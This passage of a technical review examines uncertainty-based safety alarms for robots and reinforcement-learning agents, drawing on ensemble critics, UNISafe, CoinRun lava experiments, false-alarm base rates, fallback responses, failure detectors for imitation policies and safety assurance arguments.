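The divergence was only slightly more accurate than plain variance. It let more unsafe states through, although more of the drives that used it stayed safe. The choice of threshold mattered more, since raising the divergence's threshold by 0.3 reduced balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.71. Predicted noise did much worse, as expected of a measure of chance.

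Measuring how familiar the predicted state looks, without considering the action that led to it, gave a balanced accuracy of only about 0.78. When a simulated trajectory entered a forbidden area, the world model could predict that the car had jumped back to a familiar, safe place, so the predicted state looked normal even though the transition was impossible.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs per method.

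| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not completed | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| With Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the rate with plain variance was two points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. UNISafe's advantage in uncompleted runs was much larger, at 20 points. Separating ignorance from chance therefore reduced needless caution but not the overall failure rate. However, that rate favours methods that stall more often, because a stalled run can't fail. Among completed runs, the failure rate was 22% with UNISafe's divergence and 25% with plain variance.

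Even this conclusion needs care, because the baseline is not a clear example of mixed uncertainty. Seo and colleagues call it total uncertainty, but it is the variance of the members' means, which Charpentier and colleagues use as the epistemic part. Noise can still affect this variance indirectly. If each network estimates a mean from its own 100 examples, the estimates vary by about 0.1 when the noise is 1 and by about 1 when the noise is 10. The variance is then 100 times as large, although the divergence is the same. The experiment compares an absolute measure of disagreement with one relative to noise. Plain variance also replaced more actions, so a looser threshold might have closed some of the gap.

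With another task policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, UNISafe reduced failures from 44% to 15%, but 28% of runs were not completed. Its lower level of caution therefore depends on which policy it supervises.

A real robot arm replayed 50 action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. With UNISafe, 8% still ended in failure, compared with 82% for a filter that recognised only known failures. This is strong evidence for including uncertainty in the filter, but the test didn't include a version of UNISafe that used plain variance, so it provides no evidence about separating missing knowledge from chance.

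In a separate demonstration, a new colour on the target block did not raise the uncertainty above the threshold, but larger visual changes made the robot halt. A robot would need to behave this way around repainted walls, although the team reports only selected examples.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong on familiar inputs, and that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's uncertainty. The Gaussian assumption also fits poorly when there are several distinct possible outcomes. If a block either stays put or falls, all five networks may agree on a position halfway between, with a large variance.

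They add that the filter does not account for chance and so considers only the expected violation of the safety limits. The divergence shrinks as noise grows, so in a region that is both noisy and poorly known, it may be too small to trigger the alarm, and nothing else limits the risk from the noise. An engineer who removes chance from the uncertainty alarm needs a separate limit for it, as in Hoel and colleagues' design.

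### Doubts about the measures

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) identifies several incoherencies in the entropy measures. It also questions whether total uncertainty is a sum of two parts, and reports computer vision experiments that support these concerns.

Entropy and variance splits can both count missing knowledge as chance. Suppose an ensemble has no information about an action, and its members' risk estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The total entropy is 1 bit and the members' average entropy is 0.72 bits, so the entropy formula attributes 72% of the uncertainty to chance. The variance split attributes two thirds to chance. But the action might always fail, and then a few trials would remove nearly all the uncertainty.

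Supporters can reply that 72% is the right expectation if every level of risk is equally plausible. Under that assumption, the chance part is a prediction of how much uncertainty will remain after learning, and it depends on the ensemble as much as on the environment.

The two splits can also rank actions differently. Suppose two critics give one action risks of 0% and 10%, and another action risks of 40% and 60%. The variance is four times as large for the second action (0.01 against 0.0025), but the entropy measure is larger for the first (0.052 bits against 0.029). With a risk limit of 5%, only the first disagreement affects the decision, because both critics would block the second action.

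This suggests choosing the measure to fit the decision. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a family of measures, in which each proper scoring rule gives a different split between missing knowledge and chance. Squared error gives the variance split, and log loss, the usual loss for classifiers, gives the entropy split.

Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are strongly correlated in practice. If both estimates rise and fall together, the second adds little information. Some correlation follows from the formulas. Suppose the critics' logits always have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table approximates the standard deviation of p as p(1 − p) times that of the logits.

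| Mean risk | Chance part | Ignorance part |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.00002 |
| 10% | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| 50% | 0.234 | 0.016 |

Both parts rise with the mean risk, although the critics' disagreement on the logit scale is constant.

The two estimates can correlate strongly over a whole test set and still differ in the few cases that matter. At the intersection, the limit on ignorance eliminated collisions that remained under the chance limit of 1.5. To test a particular critic, an engineer could vary the noise in a simulator while keeping the amount of data fixed, then vary the amount of data while keeping the noise fixed. The estimate of chance should respond mainly to the noise, and the estimate of ignorance mainly to the amount of data.

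### Noise that depends on the policy

Changing the policy can often remove uncertainty due to chance, which collecting more data can't do. For the truck that crossed at full speed, more data could not have reduced the risk from hidden cars, but slowing down removed almost all of it. The spread predicted by a distributional critic therefore applies only to the policy on which the critic was trained.

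Hoel and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step decision. The agent can stop with a reward of 0, or continue and choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with a higher average reward. An agent trained to maximise the average would gamble, so its critic's estimate for continuing includes the gamble's possible loss. If an engineer then makes the agent cautious without retraining it, the agent stops with 0, even though it could have continued and taken the certain 1. Hoel and colleagues solve this by retraining the critic for each level of caution.

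Separating the two kinds of uncertainty in a dynamics model, as UNISafe does, largely avoids this problem, because the noise in the next state depends on the current state and action, not on later choices. But the separation still depends on what the robot can observe. For a truck with only its own sensors, whether a car is hidden behind a building is a matter of chance, however much data the truck collects. A camera on the far side of the building would remove that uncertainty.

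## Does an uncertainty alarm come in time to prevent harm?

An alarm based on a critic's uncertainty may not protect the robot, even if that uncertainty is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. The alarm may go off where there is no danger, or too late for any action to help.

### New inputs, wrong predictions and harm

High uncertainty is direct evidence only that the input is new. The prediction for a new input can still be correct, and a wrong prediction does not always lead to harm. Discussions of uncertainty alarms often fail to distinguish between new inputs, wrong predictions and harm.

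- **A new input with a correct prediction.** Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, put unfamiliar objects such as fruit or a pan in the background of a robot arm's tasks. Sometimes the robot succeeded anyway.
- **A wrong prediction without harm.** If a critic gives a safe shortcut a 40% risk, the robot takes a longer route and loses a little time.

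Harm can also follow from a familiar input, as with the uncooperative pedestrians that Lütjens and colleagues' networks missed.

In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) state that a detector must find the novelty that raises the risk, accurately enough and early enough for the system to reach a safe state before the risk becomes unacceptable.

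### Lava in a grid and lava after a jump

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested ensembles in two kinds of simulated world. The simpler one was a 5-by-5 grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping onto the lava. Running out of time after 50 steps counted as an acceptable failure. In a harder version, the agent saw only part of the map at first and had to uncover the rest.

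The team trained deep Q-networks on a limited number of layouts and tested them on new ones, with no further learning. A single network still walked into lava on some new layouts, even after training on 1,000. Two changes made such catastrophes significantly rarer:

- **Averaging nine networks.** The agent took the action with the highest average value across nine separately trained networks. In one published example, a single member would have stepped into the lava, but the average favoured a safe move.
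- **A catastrophe classifier.** A separate network learned which actions had led straight into lava during training. It blocked any action that it rated as too dangerous, and the agent tried its next best one. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than those without it, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

The averaging cancelled individual errors and the classifier predicted danger directly, so neither change used disagreement as an alarm. The grid results show that an ensemble can make better decisions than one network, but not that its uncertainty gives useful warnings.

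The harder world was CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which the agent runs towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm) to train five agents for each training set size: 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. Combining the five agents, by majority vote or by averaging their logits for each action, did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels, though it helped slightly with 10 training levels.

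They then used the ensemble as an alarm. Each agent has a value function, which estimates the total future reward from the current state. The alarm score was

U = αμ + βσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five values, and α and β are weights. The team measured how well U predicted a fall into lava on 1,000 new levels. With 10 training levels and a window of one step, including the standard deviation gave better predictions than the mean alone. It helped less with a window of ten steps, and less with 25 training levels. Catastrophes were also much easier to predict one step ahead than ten.

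In the grid, the fatal move comes immediately before the lava, so a warning one step ahead is enough to block it. In CoinRun, the agent jumps several steps before it lands in the lava, and nothing it does in mid-air can prevent the landing, so a warning one step ahead comes too late. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why ensembles helped in the grid but not in CoinRun, although they did not test the explanation separately. They could have done so by letting the agent change direction in the air.

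A safety critic should be better able to warn before the jump. With γ = 0.95, a jump that is certain to end in lava five steps later has a Q of 0.77, well above any reasonable risk limit. PPO's value functions also predict future outcomes, but they score states rather than actions, so before take-off they give the same value whether the agent is about to jump or to wait. A critic that scores actions can give the two different values, but it has to score the jump correctly on a level it wasn't trained on, and the CoinRun agents often failed at this kind of generalisation.

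### Most alarms are false when danger is rare

The earlier example of an alarm with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% assumed that 1 action in 100 was dangerous. If only 1 step in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 steps give:

| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 |
| Safe | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 2%, are right. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

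An engineer can reduce false alarms by requiring several positive readings in a row. If the alarm requires three, and their errors are independent, the false positive rate falls to 0.0125% and the true positive rate to 73%. About 85% of alarms would then be right. In practice the gain is smaller, because consecutive readings come from nearly the same scene and tend to share their errors. The rule also delays the alarm by two steps, which may use up all the time available to prevent harm.

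*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found a tradeoff between accuracy and early warning in tests on robots. Adding up uncertainty scores from the start of a run could raise accuracy but made detection much slower. Failed runs also last longer than successful ones, which by itself raises their totals. Using a short window of recent steps balanced accuracy and early warning better.

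### When the response is itself unsafe

An alarm that is right 2% of the time can still be worth having if the response to it is harmless. In the example above, 5,085 responses prevent at most 90 accidents, so responding reduces harm only if the response causes an accident in fewer than 1.8% of cases. If responding prevents only half of those 90 accidents, the limit drops to 0.9%.

**Slowing down** is often the mildest response to an alarm, because it gains time without requiring the robot to identify the problem. A car that reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 35 m to stop from 20 m/s but only 11 m from 10 m/s. However, slowing down can be dangerous on a highway, and an agent in mid-jump can't do it at all.

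**Stopping** works for a robot arm folding a towel but not for a quadrotor, which falls if its motors stop. When Kenton and colleagues' classifier had blocked every action, the episode ended. That does no harm in a simulated grid, but a real robot is still in a physical situation and has to do something next. For example, a laboratory robot that freezes while heating a flask leaves the flask on the heat.

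**Switching to a fallback policy** keeps the robot under control. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) proposes this for a chemistry robot, triggering the switch by the variance of an ensemble trained on expert demonstrations, on the hypothesis that the variance grows with the prediction error. But the fallback may be no better prepared for the situation than the policy it replaces. If neither was trained on ice, switching between them on an icy floor may achieve nothing. The handover can also happen at a speed or in a posture that the fallback rarely met in training. UNISafe's fallback policy reduces this problem by taking over while a familiar safe action is still available. An engineer can test any fallback by starting it in the states where alarms went off and counting the failures.

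**Asking a person** can add knowledge missing from the training data, but people are slow. Suppose a supervisor needs five seconds to understand the scene and take control of a robot that makes ten decisions a second. The alarm then has to come 50 steps before the harm, five times the longest window that Kenton and colleagues tested. They had this use in mind and noted that false alarms waste the person's time, but their experiment involved no people. With a false alarm every two seconds, the supervisor could not finish examining one before the next arrived.

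### Alarms on robot policies since 2025

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares alarms for robot arms that learn by imitating people. Most of the methods learn a score from successful demonstrations only. An alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold that varies during the task. As in UNISafe, conformal prediction sets the threshold to limit false alarms in familiar conditions.

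Xu and colleagues left trained ensembles out of the comparison because ensembles take a lot of computation and because random network distillation (RND) had done better in earlier work. RND trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose random weights never change. The copy is accurate on data like its training data and usually poor elsewhere, so the copying error serves as the measure of uncertainty in place of disagreement between ensemble members.

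The paper's own score, logpZO, uses a network that transforms familiar observations into approximately Gaussian noise. An observation whose transformed value is far from zero is probably unfamiliar. The score most like an ensemble's was STAC, which samples 256 action sequences from a single policy at each decision and measures how far they differ from the previous decision's sequences over the time steps they share. The inconsistency it measures may have causes other than missing data.

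In 16 simulated comparisons of accuracy, logpZO was among the three best methods 11 times, RND 10 times and STAC 9 times. With the best method chosen for each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. An engineer who had to choose one method in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

STAC was also too slow. On one task, it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 for logpZO. Its alarms usually came later than the average time a successful run took to finish. The faster methods raised alarms earlier than that, but not necessarily before the failure. In the published examples of logpZO, the alarm went off as a part slipped from the gripper, as two arms dropped a hammer and as a towel fold failed. Such an alarm can stop the robot from making things worse, but it doesn't prevent the failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*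 (2026) states that its monitor detects failures as they occur and is not meant to predict them.

On the real robots, unfamiliar starting conditions such as a crumpled towel caused many false alarms. With thresholds set under familiar conditions, some methods flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest setting new thresholds from successful runs in each new setting, but no one can collect such runs for an unforeseen situation.

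Römer and colleagues made the missing comparison with ensembles. Their policies use flow matching, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions by following a learned direction over many small steps. They fine-tuned one pre-trained policy twice, with the data in a different order each time, and measured the squared difference between the two networks' directions. They weighted each difference by s/(1 − s), where s runs from 0 at the start of the process to 1 at the end, so a difference at s = 0.9 counts nine times as much as an equal one at s = 0.5.

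This two-network ensemble had an average balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for logpZO. It was much better at ignoring harmless novelty, raising no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for a version of RND that uses only observations. This is probably because the ensemble compares proposed actions, and two networks can propose the same way to lift a bowl whatever is in the background.

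The ensemble's lead nearly disappeared on a measure that also rewards early alarms. It averaged 0.60, and at least one other method reached 0.58. On the real robot, an ensemble of four networks reached 78% balanced accuracy and added 251 milliseconds to each decision, while an ensemble of two reached 73% and added 89 milliseconds. These are ensembles of policies, so the results apply to safety critics only by analogy.

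Computing time is a bigger obstacle for methods that avoid training a second policy. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) put a Bayesian last layer on a single pre-trained policy. The best version of their method was 79% accurate on one simulated benchmark, and its alarms came after 47% of the maximum episode length on average. Ensembles of two trained policies did better on another benchmark. All seven single-policy estimators they timed needed at least half a second per decision, and the best version of their method needed 1.85 seconds on one policy. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels over 90 cm in that time. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues call real-time uncertainty estimation for robot policies an open problem.

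### Raising the alarm before deployment

The timing problem is easier if the alarm goes off before a new policy runs on the robot. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) presents UARL (uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning), which uses an ensemble of reward critics for this early check. An engineer first records some runs in the target environment with an existing safe policy. The critics, trained in simulation, then evaluate the recordings. If they disagree too much, the new policy stays in the simulator and trains further with a wider range of one condition, such as the robot's mass.

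To make the critics disagree outside familiar conditions, training adds a penalty on simulated data from the widened range. If e is the gap between a critic's estimate and its own temporal-difference target, the penalty is proportional to

exp(−e²/2δ²)

With the paper's δ of 0.01, the expression falls from 1 at a gap of 0 to 0.61 at a gap of 0.01 and 0.01 at a gap of 0.03, so the penalty pushes each critic away from its target. But the formula doesn't make the critics move in different directions. If they all raised their estimates by 0.03, the penalty would be just as low and they would still agree. The method relies on their random starting points to spread them out.

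On a simulated four-legged robot with a changing body mass, UARL separated familiar from unfamiliar masses more consistently than four other methods with critic ensembles. When policies ran in the simulated target environment without the check, higher disagreement among the critics went with lower reward, so the check carried information about performance.

The physical test used ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, and ten recorded runs. The check rejected a policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body. After further training with up to 3 kg, the policy passed. It then walked for 60 seconds at a time on concrete, carpet and a coated stone floor, and carried a 3 kg load, without a failure. Because these trials used only the accepted policy, they do not show that the rejected one would have failed. Running both policies with the robot in a harness would have shown whether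 it did.

Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that low disagreement is not enough to show that an environment is familiar. The check also covers only the conditions in the recordings. A robot that passes on dry concrete in summer has not been tested on ice, so it still needs an alarm while it is running. Because UARL varies one condition at a time, it may also miss combinations, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor.

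### What a safety assurance argument requires

Before a certifier accepts such an alarm, the developer has to explain how it makes the whole system safe. Eilers and colleagues use a safety assurance argument, which breaks a broad claim, such as "the remaining risk of hitting an obstacle is low enough", into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The uncertainty monitor is one of several measures in the argument and is meant to limit the effects of errors that remain after development.

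One example is an ensemble of agents that move through a 10-by-10 grid containing one obstacle of a kind not seen in training. The monitor counts how many agents choose each of the four directions and computes the variance of the counts. With eight agents, a unanimous vote (8, 0, 0, 0) has a variance of 12 and an even split (2, 2, 2, 2) has a variance of 0, so a low variance signals uncertainty. But a vote of (4, 4, 0, 0) also has a low variance, 4, even if the agents are split between two equally safe routes.

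To remove such false alarms, an improved monitor replaces the unfamiliar obstacle with a familiar one, repeats the vote and compares the two variances. A split between two safe routes appears in both votes, so it cancels out. But this method requires knowing which object is unfamiliar, and identifying that object is a large part of what the monitor is meant to do.

| Monitor | Missed hazards | False alarms |
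|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | none |
| Variance of the votes | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Compared with a familiar obstacle | 0.25% | 11.2% |

Only the improved monitor would satisfy a safety claim that allowed 0.3% missed hazards. However, Eilers and colleagues assume that an agent always takes another route after an alarm and never hits the obstacle. The table therefore measures detection but not whether the response succeeds.

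Engineers also have to address defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. For example, the description of the operating environment may be incomplete, the tests may not cover rare cases, or the list of possible causes of error may have gaps. In the approach Eilers and colleagues adopt, confidence in the argument grows as engineers rule out more defeaters.

For an alarm on a real robot, the assumption about the response would be an obvious reason to doubt the safety argument. To remove that doubt, a developer would have to measure how long before harm the alarm goes off, compare this with the time the response takes, and test the response in the situations that trigger it. Showing with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 0.3% of hazardous encounters takes about 1,000 independent encounters without a failure. Eilers and colleagues could check every position of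 the agent and the obstacle because their grid was small, but they say that certification would need further work on more realistic applications.
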